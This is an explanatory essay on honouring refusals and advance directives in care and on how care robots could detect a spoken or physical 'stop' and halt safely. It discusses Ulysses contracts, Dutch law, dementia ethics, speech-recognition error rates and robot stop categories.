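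If she is still refusing when the limit passes, the carers check whether the conditions for restraint are met. She cannot make this decision even with help, the smaller wash is in her best interests, damage to her skin is now likely, and they have tried the gentler options. One carer may then hold her hands and talk to her quietly while the other cleans only the soiled area. They stop if her distress becomes worse than the harm they are trying to prevent. The robot does not hold her, because two people who can see her face are available. Afterwards, the carers record what they did and how she reacted.

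But if she is clean enough and refuses her weekly shower, the carers accept the "no" and offer something else the next day. If she refuses all week, they check her skin and look again for a cause, but keeping to a bathing schedule does not justify force.

If she soils herself and refuses washing several times in a week, the carers should look for ways to prevent the soiling, perhaps by taking her to the toilet earlier or treating a bowel problem. They should also compare how she reacts to the robot with how she reacts to people. If she regularly fights the robot but lets a carer wash her, the home should stop using the robot to wash her.

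## When an earlier decision conflicts with the present refusal

Before her illness, the woman in the bath told her daughter never to let her go dirty. The stroke patient might make a similar request on a calm morning: "I always give up too soon, so ignore me when I say stop." Both are asking someone to carry on even if they later refuse. Psychiatry has the most experience with such requests, because some mental illnesses come and go, and people who have them can often predict what they will refuse.

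### Self-binding directives

A self-binding directive is an instruction a person gives while they have decision-making capacity, asking others to carry on even if they later refuse. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after a story in Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song was deadly to sailors, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. A person with bipolar disorder might likewise ask a hospital to admit and medicate them at the start of a manic episode, even if they refuse at the time and say they have never felt better.

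Many advance directives apply to people who can't say what they want, such as unconscious patients. A self-binding directive matters only when the person is awake and objecting, so carrying it out requires someone willing to use force.

Supporters of Ulysses contracts disagree about whether the person must have lost capacity before the contract takes effect. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes contracts meant to bind people who are probably still legally competent, such as someone with an addiction who craves the drug. Researchers at King's College London favour a "capacity-sensitive" directive, which takes effect only once the person can no longer make the treatment decision. Without that condition, a clinician could force treatment on someone who has simply reconsidered.

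### The Dutch procedure

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with legal rules for these directives. It introduced the rules in 2008 and revised them in 2020, in its Law on Compulsory Mental Health Care. They cover psychiatric illness, but dementia comes under the separate Care and Coercion Act, so the woman in the bath could not use them.

Anyone aged 16 or over can make a directive if an independent doctor confirms that they have capacity to decide about the care in question. The patient and the clinician in charge of their care write it together. Under the legal text on the Dutch government's consultation site, Internetconsultatie.nl, they must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory care, the kinds of care allowed, how long it may last and the conditions for ending it. They also set an expiry date for the directive and list the relatives or friends to contact. The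 patient, the clinician and the institution's medical director sign it.

Suppose a man with bipolar disorder writes a directive with his clinician's help, naming three nights without sleep and a burst of reckless spending as his warning signs. When they appear, he refuses to go to hospital. According to a factsheet from the Dutch care provider Fivoor (2020), his clinician then alerts the medical director, and an independent psychiatrist who has the directive examines him. The public prosecutor then applies to a court, and a judge has three working days to rule. The clinician therefore cannot activate the directive alone.

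The patient can revoke the directive, but only by the procedure he used to make it, including the capacity assessment and the signatures. This stops him from revoking it during a manic episode. It also inconveniences him if he is well and has changed his mind, though he has some protection in the meantime. Nauta and Meynen explain in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* that Dutch law requires clinicians to respect a capable patient's wishes unless the patient's life is in danger or other people are at serious risk.

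The procedure is thorough but slow, and few people use it. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three European countries, found that legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, by which time the man may have spent his savings. Of the 15,655 authorisations for compulsory care in 2023, only 0.2%, or about three a month, were based on a self-binding directive, according to Dwang in de zorg's *Ketenmonitor Wvggz* (2024).

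A draft bill would let the clinician start temporary compulsory care once the prosecutor had applied to the court, without waiting for the judge. That would help the man with the savings, but he would spend the first days of forced treatment before a judge had heard his objection. The draft also requires him to meet the general criteria for compulsory care, which include serious harm resulting from his illness. Some patients want a directive so that clinicians can step in before such harm occurs.

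### What patients and clinicians think of them

Many people with bipolar disorder like the idea of self-binding directives. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in late 2017. Of 932 respondents who reported a clinical diagnosis, 719 (77%) thought self-binding was a good idea, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) thought it was not.

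The researchers also analysed the written reasons of 565 respondents, of whom 463 (82%) supported self-binding. Of the supporters, 411 said illness distorts their thinking. One supporter gave staff permission to detain them and said, "It gives back the power to me." Of the 65 opponents, 26 argued that their thinking while ill can still be valid. One opponent enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and expected a psychiatrist to press for an agreement to treat it anyway. Another had controlling relatives and feared being committed to a directive forever.

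Of the supporters, 36% had been through compulsory detention, compared with 25% of the opponents, so their support doesn't seem to come from a lack of experience with forced treatment.

The survey has two weaknesses. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed it, even counting carers. Respondents also read that some people think self-binding is a good idea before they answered whether a care plan should stand even if the person no longer agrees with it when ill. The question did not mention force, so a respondent could have said yes while thinking of a plan to stay at home.

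van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed people in the Netherlands with first-hand experience: seven patients who had directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. One patient never became dangerous enough for ordinary compulsory admission and needed the directive to get into hospital at all. Another used it to rule out an institution where she knew too many people. A psychologist described a patient whose hospital stays could double in length when medication started late. The interviewees also worried about instructions that nobody could carry out, directives that staff could not find in a crisis, and patients who felt let down when staff ignored what they had written.

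The researchers found these patients through professionals who worked with directives, so people who had given up on theirs were unlikely to take part. Interviews also can't show whether patients with directives fare better than those without them. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, found 50 articles giving reasons for or against the directives, and King's College London reports that pilot projects are still needed. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) announced that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, but literature reviews and interviews can't establish that. In future trials, counting the compulsory admissions avoided won't be enough to measure success because, as Gergel and colleagues point out, a patient may have written the directive to arrange such an admission.

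When the episode ends, people with bipolar disorder, unlike the woman in the bath, can find out what others did to them, complain about it and rewrite the directive.

### Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska on dementia

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) argues that an earlier decision can keep its authority even if the person never recovers. He begins by asking why anyone should respect a choice that is bad for the person who makes it. His answer is that autonomy allows people to shape their lives by their own values. He finds it inadequate to say that people usually know their own interests best, because we also respect the choices of smokers who agree that smoking is bad for them.

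Dworkin argues that someone with serious dementia has lost the ability to shape her own life, which is the ability autonomy protects. Others must still act in her best interests, but she has no right to make decisions that go against those interests. Her earlier self did have the ability to shape her life, and how she lives at the end is part of that life. Her earlier decisions therefore still have authority, which Dworkin calls precedent autonomy.

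Dworkin considers a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If the patient is clear-headed when he begs, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. If an accident has deranged him and he will be appalled when he recovers, Dworkin thinks they should withhold it. The patient would regret the transfusion in both cases, so the right decision depends on whether he was still able to change his mind when he asked for it.

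Dworkin admits that this has "austere consequences". A person with dementia might plead for treatment that would save her life, and respecting her autonomy would require doctors to refuse because of a document she signed years ago. He accepts that the doctors may have good reasons to treat her anyway, but insists that doing so would violate her autonomy.

Dworkin's best-known example comes from his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. A medical student, Andrew Firlik, had met Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom he described as "one of the happiest people I have known" (Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing everything but palliative care if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. Treatment would serve what Dworkin calls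 her experiential interests, such as enjoying her days, but damage her critical interests, meaning her convictions about what makes her life as a whole a good one. Dworkin would follow the directive and withhold the antibiotics.

The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995, in *Dworkin on Dementia*, that this would deprive Margo of a life she enjoys for the sake of convictions she no longer holds, and give her nothing she could notice or care about. Dresser also doubts that most people plan their lives as a coherent story. She points out that people sign directives without the information a doctor must give before an operation, so they may picture dementia as unbroken misery and never be corrected.

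Dworkin's defenders can answer the point about information by asking for better-informed directives. Margo's happiness is harder for them to answer, because they must hold that her life can go worse in a way she will never experience, as many people believe happens when someone secretly breaks a promise to them. That is plausible, but such a harm would have to be very serious to outweigh the life of someone who is enjoying herself.

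Dresser's view also has a problem. If only present interests count, relatives could feed meat to a lifelong vegetarian who now likes the taste without wronging her, and people would have little say over their last years. Dresser can reply that earlier wishes may still guide care when following them does the present person no serious harm. The vegetarian can have a different dinner she enjoys, so keeping to her old principle does her little harm, whereas following Margo's directive would lead to her death.

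Both of these views leave the present person with very little authority. Dresser protects her welfare, but other people still judge what that is. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes Dworkin's claim that patients like Margo can no longer form critical interests or act autonomously. For Jaworska, the ability that matters is valuing, which goes beyond wanting. Someone who values a thing thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and may feel proud or ashamed of how they live up to it. A man with Alzheimer's who dismisses bingo as a way to fill time but takes pride in helping with a research project values that work, even if he can't remember last week or describe his life as a whole. Carers can then help him with the practical reasoning he finds difficult.

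Dworkin could object that caring about something today does not qualify a person to overturn a decision about an entire life. Jaworska answers that healthy people also value many things without fitting them into a life plan, and nobody thinks this makes their choices less their own. In practice, it is still difficult to tell a value from a habit or a passing wish when a person has few words left. Once the person can no longer value anything, Jaworska's argument stops applying, and the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser returns.

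Canadian courts faced this conflict in *Bentley v Maplewood*, which Hall discusses alongside Margo in *Dementia, Decision-Making, and the Modern (Adult) Guardianship Paradigm*. Margaret Bentley, a former nurse with advanced Alzheimer's disease, had written that she wanted no food or drink if she reached such a state. Her family asked her care home to stop feeding her. But she opened her mouth for the spoon, and the courts treated this as present consent.

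The three writers disagree less about the wash than about Margo. Dworkin requires an actual past decision that anticipated the present circumstances, and says consistency with someone's former habits is not enough. The woman told her daughter not to let her go dirty, but she probably never imagined a machine washing her while she fought it off, so even on Dworkin's theory her remark is mainly evidence about her best interests. Dresser would count her fear against the wash and the pain of broken skin in favour of it. Jaworska would ask why she says no. If the woman has always minded strangers seeing her undressed and still does, she is defending something she values, and may only be asking for a familiar carer with a large towel.

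### A written request and a withdrawn arm

In April 2016, a doctor in a nursing home in The Hague, the Netherlands, ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. She had asked for euthanasia in writing while she had capacity, but in one version of her request she asked for it when she herself thought the time was right. By 2016 she could no longer make that judgment.

According to *Reaction on behalf of the Dutch Bishop’s Conference* (2020), written by opponents of euthanasia, she withdrew her arm when the doctor tried to insert a drip, and the doctor then put a sedative in her coffee. The review committee that first examined the case recorded that the doctor gave her the sedative before trying to insert the drip. It also recorded that she tried to get up while the doctor was giving the lethal drugs, and that her relatives held her.

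Prosecutors accused the doctor of murder, the first such prosecution since the euthanasia law took effect in 2002. They argued that the doctor should have done more to find out whether the patient still wanted to die (Dutch News, *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient*, 2020). A district court acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the case then went to the Supreme Court to clarify the law. This type of appeal could not undo the acquittal (Asscher and van de Vathorst, *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*, 2020).

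The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) found no error in it. The court held that a doctor may act on a written request for euthanasia from someone who can no longer express their will, if the request specifically covers advanced dementia. Doctors may use other evidence of what the patient meant to interpret unclear wording. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and two independent doctors should give their views beforehand. What the patient says or does can still rule out euthanasia if it shows that their condition is not the one they described in the request.

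The court's position lies between Dworkin's and Dresser's, because it requires both a past decision and present suffering. Margo would not qualify, whatever she had signed, because she was content. Such cases are also rare. Medical Xpress (2020) reported fewer than 20 among people with advanced dementia between 2002 and the 2019 trial.

The part of the ruling about sedation is harder to defend. The court said that a doctor may give medication beforehand if the patient might behave irrationally or unpredictably. So the doctor may give her a drug that prevents the very behaviour that could stop the procedure. The best defence is that the two independent doctors will already have considered her conduct over a longer period, and that flinching from a needle is weak evidence of whether someone wants to live. That may be true of a flinch, but if nobody can tell whether a movement is a reflex or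 a refusal, the doctor should stop and find out, because death cannot be reversed.

### A birth plan and a later request

In labour the conflict is often reversed, with a woman refusing pain relief beforehand and then asking for it. Suppose she has written "no epidural, even if I beg", refusing an injection near the spine that numbs the lower body, and after ten hours she begs for one.

Some women write such instructions because they expect labour to affect their judgment. *The Ulysses contract in obstetrics* (2013) accepts that labour can do this and treats birth plans as a form of Ulysses contract, but concludes that a clear choice during labour should replace the earlier one. Dworkin would presumably agree if the woman still has capacity, since she would be like the clear-headed Jehovah's Witness. If this is her first child, she may also know now what a contraction feels like, which she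 didn't know when she wrote the plan.

The midwife still has a reason to mention the plan. A woman who strongly wanted to avoid an epidural may be asking for help with one terrible half-hour, and may be glad of a reminder. But reminding her can turn into stalling. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a woman, Fiona, who repeatedly asked for opiates while her midwife kept putting off the decision. She eventually agreed to go without and gave birth about ten minutes later. Afterwards she did not regret going without the drugs but, like Dax Cowart, she still objected to how she had been treated, because she felt that the midwife had not listened to her.

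A midwife can avoid delaying the epidural by calling the anaesthetist straight away. While they wait, she can say, "You wrote that you didn't want this. Do you want it now?" If the woman says yes, she gets it as soon as it is safe.

Medical Xpress' *Women experiencing delay in labour willing to forsake their own birth plans* (2015) reports interviews with 18 women whose labour had slowed. Many were willing to give up the birth they had planned when complications arose.

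### Could a robot's menu hold a binding instruction?

Some earlier instructions deserve more trust than others. Suppose the shoulder robot has a setting called "Continue for up to 60 seconds after I say stop". The table compares what makes an instruction credible with what the robot's designers would have to build.

| Feature | Why it matters | What the designers would need to provide |
|---|---|---|
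| Recent | People change their minds and forget to update documents | A prompt to renew the setting every few weeks |
| Specific | A general wish may not fit the situation | Separate choices for each exercise, force and number of seconds |
| Informed by experience | People predict unfamiliar pain badly | No access to the setting until the patient has completed, and stopped, several sessions |
| Limited in time | An open-ended permission can trap someone | A short maximum and an expiry date, after which "stop" works normally |
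| Confirmed by someone who does not benefit | Staff, relatives or the manufacturer may gain from finished sessions | A conversation with an independent clinician, who also checks capacity |

Software could handle the first four rows quite well, perhaps better than a paper form that sits in a drawer for years. Fivoor similarly recommends Dutch directives mainly for patients who have already had treatment and know their preferences. The last row needs a person. Ticking a box during installation, while a technician waits to leave, would not meet it, and a setting that is on by default would be worse because the patient might never have chosen it.

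Even a setting with all five features would lack a reliable way to tell when it should take effect. A capacity-sensitive directive applies only once the person can no longer decide, and in the Dutch system a psychiatrist, a prosecutor and a judge all examine the case before forced treatment begins. The robot would have to judge the person's capacity in seconds, from a voice and a few force readings. The stroke patient has probably not lost capacity anyway. If so, "stop" is a new decision by the same person who chose the setting, and it should override the setting.

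A menu is much better suited to instructions about how to stop. The man in the lift could choose in advance that if he panics halfway, and the wheelchair and the bed are equally safe and close, the machine should take him to the wheelchair. The machine would still be ending the lift as he asked, and he could change the destination by saying so.

The woman with dementia would have needed to give her instructions soon after her diagnosis, when she could still discuss them. She could have told a nurse which people may wash her, whether she would accept a towel bath, whether someone may hold her hands if her skin is at risk, and whether a machine may touch her at all. The nurse could have reviewed her answers with her every few months for as long as she was able. In England, these wishes would guide a best-interests decision but would not oblige anyone to use force. Her carers would still learn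 far more from them than from her daughter's memory of a remark about never going dirty.

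## How a robot recognises a stop request and halts safely

The man in the lift can choose in advance where the machine should take him if he panics, but this helps only if the machine detects the panic. It has to recognise a word, gesture or push, estimate how likely it is to be a refusal, and then get him down without dropping him. Software is often least accurate at interpreting these signals from the people who need the most care.

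### Consent as a problem for robotics

Much research on human-robot interaction measures what people like robots to do. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, argued that this research leaves out consent. For example, people generally prefer a robot to approach from the front, but someone in the path of a car would welcome a robot pushing them out of the way from behind.

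Five kinds of consent come from the law on deliberate wrongs such as battery. Actual consent is real willingness, which a person may state or just show. Apparent consent rests on a reasonable but mistaken belief that someone is willing, as when a nurse takes the blood pressure of a patient who dislikes physical contact but has given no sign of it. Presumed consent applies when someone would agree if there were time to ask, as when a stranger pushes a child out of traffic. Constructive consent lets someone act despite an explicit objection, as when a police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident. Reluctant consent is the kind a taxi passenger gives by sitting silently while being driven through streets that bring back a trauma.

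Sarathy and colleagues call constructive consent rare and controversial, so it is a poor basis for a wash that happens every morning. Designers could easily misuse it by assuming that any sensible person wants to be clean and programming the robot to carry on through a "no". Reluctant consent is more useful. A woman who goes stiff and shuts her eyes during a wash has not said no, but the robot has a reason to offer her the cloth.

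The same paper sorts signals by whether the person grants consent, denies it, withholds it for now, revokes it or attaches a condition. "No" denies consent if the person never agreed and revokes it if they did. "Not yet" means the robot should come back later. The robot also has to work out which action the signal refers to, since the man in the lift, for example, may object only to a strap.

Sarathy and colleagues concluded that a robot needs a built-in way to suppress even its automatic movements when consent changes. They left open whether it should act on a signal immediately or ask for confirmation first. The shoulder protocol stops first and then asks. The paper by Sarathy and colleagues is a research agenda with examples mainly from restaurants, and they did not build or test a robot.

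*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research showing that roboticists confuse consent to data collection with consent to physical contact. A care home might make this mistake by treating a form that permits cameras as permission for a robot to undress someone. Berzuk (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, asks whether people can give informed consent to robots that smile or hesitate like humans, because such behaviour triggers social instincts. If it does, some people may avoid saying "stop" out of politeness to the robot.

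### Detecting a spoken stop

Many talking robots first turn sound into text. A simple program then searches the text for "stop", while newer systems use a language model to infer what the speaker wants from the whole sentence.

*StretchBot* (2026) uses a language model to guide people through stretching exercises. Under its instructions, the model should end the routine if the user wants to stop, or if it determines that stopping is necessary for safety or well-being. These instructions rightly favour stopping. But the model should also encourage a user who has not yet managed an exercise, so if the software fails to recognise "enough", the model may encourage the user instead of ending the routine.

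*Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a robot that touches people, an earlier model of the one that prompts Brian Marquis in New Hampshire. It scratched the arms of 18 people aged 74 to 90, fed them apple sauce and wiped their forearms with a dry cloth. They could tell it to move elsewhere, speed up or press less hard. After each remark, the robot paused while a language model chose a change. On average, the changed movement began 1.7 seconds after the remark ended. If a remark was vague, such as "This doesn't feel good", the robot kept its plan and asked an open question, which it did for 17% of remarks.

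Asking is sensible, but the robot paused late because the speech service sent the text only after the person had finished speaking. The robot kept moving until then, and at its top speed of 10 centimetres per second, it could travel another 20 centimetres during a two-second sentence such as "please stop, that's hurting my elbow".

A separate detector that listens for only one or two words could halt the arm sooner and leave the language model to interpret the sentence afterwards. *Optimizing Dysarthria Wake-Up Word Spotting* (2024) describes such a detector for Mandarin speakers with dysarthria, which is slurred speech caused by a disorder affecting the muscles used for speaking. It learns from a small sample of one person's voice and has a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%. A much higher rate could be acceptable in a shoulder robot if it meant missing fewer stop requests.

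Wang and colleagues also ran trials in which the robot listened and paused but ignored every instruction. People noticed when it was scratching the wrong place. But when it was wiping their arms, they rated the trial about as successful as one in which it obeyed them. Pressure is hard to judge, and they seem to have assumed it changed when they asked. A manufacturer therefore has to check the recorded forces, because customers may be satisfied even if the robot doesn't ease off when told to.

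### How often the software mishears

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

Average error rates for recognising slurred (dysarthric) speech have become fairly low. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, compared 25 systems on 11,218 recordings. The best had an error rate of 13.4% without special training. Training another system on dysarthric speakers cut its error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%. Telling the systems the speaker's diagnosis did not help, and made several worse.

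Speech recognition software does much worse with severe impairments than the averages suggest. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, had an error rate of 11% for the group with the mildest impairments and 68% for the group with the most severe.

Training a speech recogniser on one person's voice can make it much more accurate for that person. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, adapted Whisper to his own speech at home, and its error rate on 100 new utterances fell from 30% to 12% (Condado and Lobo, 2026, *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*). *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) reports that a system personalised for a German speaker reached 9.7% on one measure and 7.8% on another. Each result comes from a single speaker, but a care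 home could record each resident's voice before the robot's first day.

A stroke can also cause aphasia, a language impairment that may make the person say the wrong word or only part of one. *AphaVoice* (2026) cites earlier findings of error rates from 20% to 60% for such speech, with an average of 38%. The recordings Moure and colleagues used for their comparison included no stroke patients, so their lower figures may not apply to the person with the stiff shoulder.

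When someone says only "stop", a recogniser also has no neighbouring words to help it resolve an unclear sound. *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (Davudova, Gruia and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper, a speech recogniser, on recordings of 87 stroke patients naming pictures, mostly in one word. Whisper did poorly until the researchers trained it on similar recordings, which cut its errors on patients' speech by 71%. The improvement did not carry over well to single words from dysarthric speakers in another collection.

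Dementia makes speech slower and quieter. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, analysed recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to a voice assistant. The speech recognition error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for those with normal cognition, but no higher for people with mild impairment. In German recordings, *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) found more errors with mild impairment, and still more with dementia. The results may differ because of the tasks, since reading a command aloud is easier than finding one's own words. Cohn and colleagues left out four people with severe impairment, some of whom could not finish the sentences. The woman in the bath may well be more like them, and she would be speaking over running water.

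These figures don't measure how often a robot would miss a "stop". Short, common words may be easier to recognise than the average word, and a frightened person may be harder to understand than someone reading a command in a quiet room. Repeating the word helps less than it would if each miss were independent, because whatever caused the first miss will often cause the second when the same voice says the same word. If misses were independent, software that misses 38% of words would miss two "stops" in a row about 14% of the time.

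Speech recognisers also transcribe words that nobody said. Moure and colleagues mention models that get stuck in a loop and write "no no no no" hundreds of times. Condado and Lobo cite research in which Whisper sometimes produced whole phrases that nobody had spoken, more often for people with aphasia. A false "yes, carry on" could restart a painful stretch, which is worse than the needless pause caused by a false "no". A robot should therefore require stronger evidence to resume than to stop, such as a "yes" together with a button press.

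### Pushes, gestures and signs of pain

A robot can also detect resistance. When a person pushes against a moving arm, the motor draws more current and force sensors in the joints or wrist register the load. The robot in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) stops a joint when that joint meets too much resistance. During that study, an operating error brought the robot's arm into contact with the user's torso but caused no injury. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) describes caregiving robots that make an emergency stop when the force exceeds a set limit.

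Engineers set force limits to prevent injury, and a frail woman may push a sponge away with far less force than those limits. The volunteers who tried the robots in *Embodiment Meets Environment* were 20 to 26 years old. Touch-sensitive skin can detect lighter contact. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) describes a robot arm with such a skin that draws back when pressed. But the participants were playing a game in which they pressed coloured pads with one finger, which is very different from struggling against a machine that is holding them.

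A robot also can't tell from force alone what caused it. A stroke patient's stiff muscles resist a stretch even when the patient wants it to continue, and a spasm can register as a shove. The robot could compare each push with that patient's usual resistance at the same joint angle and treat a sudden difference as a possible refusal.

A camera system recognises gestures by estimating where the person's joints are in each image and comparing their movement with known patterns, such as a raised palm or a hand pushing outwards. In a bathroom, towels, steam and the robot's own arms block the view, and many people would object to the camera. Sensors on the skin can measure muscle activity instead. The study of users with quadriplegia used five hand and wrist gestures to steer the robot, and a designer could reserve one for "stop". A reserved gesture suits the shoulder patient better than someone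 with dementia, who may not remember it.

Software that looks for pain in a face generally checks for a lowered brow, tightened eyelids, a wrinkled nose or raised upper lip, and closed eyes. It can also check the voice for sudden changes in pitch, loudness and roughness. Both methods are weak in the cases that matter here, because a stroke can paralyse half the face and dementia can change how a person shows pain. Even a perfect pain detector would not detect refusals. The shoulder patient may grimace and want to go on, and the man in the lift may feel no pain when he asks to get down. A robot that detects signs of pain has good reason to ease off and ask, but it should not ignore a "stop" because it detects none.

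### A rule for uncertain signals

A robot therefore has to act on a probability. The earlier rule for pausing counted the cost of a pause only when nobody had refused. But hanging in mid-air is bad for a man whether or not he asked for it, so here the harm of halting, *D*, counts in both cases. If *p* is the chance that the person really meant to refuse and *H* is the harm of carrying on against a real refusal, the robot should halt when:

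*p* > *D* ÷ *H*

If *D* is 1 and *H* is 20, the threshold is 5%.

In the shoulder example, suppose one groan in 50 is a refusal. A groan alone then gives a *p* of 2%, so the robot eases off but does not halt. If the patient also pulls the arm away, and people do this ten times as often when they are refusing as when they are not, the odds of a refusal rise from 1:49 to 10:49. This raises *p* to about 17%, and the robot halts.

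The estimate of *p* should also reflect how accurately the software transcribes the person's speech. If it gets a third of someone's words wrong, an unintelligible sound from them may well be a "stop", and an empty transcript is weak evidence that they said nothing. The robot should halt more readily for such a person, even though the threshold stays the same.

When *D* is greater than *H*, the threshold is above 100%, so an immediate halt is never right, however certain the refusal. This applies to the man in mid-air if freezing would leave him hanging. But the machine can also go to the nearest safe stopping point, so it doesn't necessarily have to carry on to the wheelchair. Suppose the detour does a harm of 1, plus 4 if he really did refuse and has to put up with a few more seconds in the machine's arms. Suppose also that *H* is 20 and the harm of freezing is 30.

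| Chance that he meant to refuse | Carry on as planned | Freeze | Go to the safe stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 30 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 2 | 30 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 20 | 30 | 5 |

The safe stopping point is best once *p* exceeds about 6%. All of these numbers are invented, but the order in the bottom row would stay the same even if they changed a lot.

Many people would object to this whole approach because a refusal is not just another factor to weigh. A physiotherapist who weighed a patient's "no" against the benefit to the shoulder would misunderstand what a "no" is. The formula makes this mistake easy. If designers included the lost benefit of treatment in *D* and set it at 25, the robot would never let go of the shoulder, even when it was certain the patient had refused.

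The objection is right about clear refusals, but it can't replace the formula when the signal is unclear. A robot that would not risk overriding someone would halt at every cough and never complete a lift. Designers can reconcile the two by limiting how the robot uses the formula. The robot can use it to judge whether a groan is a refusal, but once the person has plainly refused, it should use the formula only to choose the safest way to stop. *D* should therefore include injuries that stopping would cause, such as those from a fall, and leave out the benefit of finishing, as on the narrow reading of the Canadian exception for dangerous stops.

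### Ways to halt a machine

Engineers distinguish stops by what starts them. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. Sensors trigger a protective stop, for example when someone breaks a light beam around a factory robot. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, quotes a requirement in the standard ISO 13850 that an emergency stop must not be a substitute for other safeguards. A care robot that relied on somebody shouting in time to keep it safe would not meet this requirement.

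IEC 60204-1, a separate standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. A care robot most often needs the stop in the last row of the table, which is not one of the standard's categories.

| Stop | What the machine does | The man in mid-air |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | May drop or sag unless brakes hold the arms |
| Category 1 | Brakes under control, then cuts power | Hangs still, if the brakes hold |
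| Category 2 | Brakes under control and keeps the power on | Hangs still, and the machine can still move him |
| Controlled return to rest | Moves to the nearest safe stopping point, then stops | Ends up on the mattress or the seat |

According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), an emergency stop should generally be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power off, but the standard allows exceptions when keeping the power on prevents another hazard. A robot holding a person is a good candidate for this exception. The survey also warns that freezing a walking robot in mid-stride may make it fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the safe state of a factory humanoid as standing in balance rather than collapsing with the power off.

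After any stop, that factory robot stays still until a worker resets it by hand. Some industrial rules allow a robot to resume automatically after a protective stop, for instance when the worker has stepped out of its area. Automatic resumption would be a bad rule in care, because the person can't step away. A fresh "yes" should take the place of the manual reset, and a robot that has waited a while must also check where the person's limbs are before it moves.

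### AIREC and the man in the lift

The Japanese robot AIREC shows how far care robots are from recognising a stop request and halting safely. Miller and colleagues trained its control software in simulation, where a program tried many ways of moving a model of a human body and was rewarded for good ones. They then recorded the resulting movements and replayed them on the real robot at a third of the speed. The robot carried a dummy to a wheelchair. The dummy was 155 centimetres tall but weighed only 15 kilograms, and the researchers had loosely wrapped its wrists and knees together to make it easier to handle.

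Engineers call such a replay open-loop, meaning that the robot follows the recorded movements without adjusting them to what is happening. Like the automatic cuff on Shirley Coulter's arm, the robot can't respond to anything the person says. If the dummy had been a man who shouted "put me down", the robot would have continued to the wheelchair unless somebody intervened.

AIREC stops automatically to protect its own balance and motors. It makes an emergency stop if the point through which its weight and motion press on the floor leaves a square 12 centimetres across. It also stops if a joint strains too hard or moves too far from its planned position. These joint stops happened often while the robot was lowering the dummy into the wheelchair, and the researchers could not eliminate them. If the robot were lowering a real person, it could halt with them just above the seat.

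Sudden braking can also upset the balance. In the formula that Miller and colleagues use, slowing down shifts the pressure point by roughly the height of the centre of mass times the deceleration, divided by gravity. With a centre of mass one metre up, a deceleration of 0.6 metres per second squared shifts it by 6 centimetres, from the middle of the square to the edge. A robot moving at 0.3 metres per second would need at least half a second and about 8 centimetres to stop without setting off its own alarm. The speed and height are assumptions, but a robot carrying someone needs some time to stop.

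To return the man safely, the robot has to sense his position throughout and correct its grip. Playing the recording backwards wouldn't be enough, because the same replay sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so the robot can't assume that he is in the position the recorded movement requires. If he has slipped, a reversed movement may put him down on the edge of the bed.

In simulation, the software did respond to the body it was carrying. To imitate spasms and tremors, Miller and colleagues pushed the simulated person's chest at random with forces of 300 to 500 newtons, about the weight of 30 to 50 kilograms. The software learned to wrap a hand over the person's shoulder and hold the body closer. This is a good response to a spasm, but the software would also tighten its hold on someone struggling to get free, because the training did not reward it for distinguishing a struggle from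 a spasm.

Engineers could train for stop requests in a similar way. The software already receives the position of its target, so they could switch the target from the wheelchair to the bed at random moments and reward the software for getting the person back safely. Miller and colleagues did not try this, and AIREC is not ready for a patient. Each shoulder motor would need about 375 newton-metres of torque to hold a 50-kilogram person, but the present motors are rated for 220. The researchers also consider touch sensors over the whole body essential. Earlier Japanese robots lifted real people, and *CART-MPC* (2025) reports that some had a capacity of up to 80 kilograms, but a carer had to help with steps such as lifting the legs.

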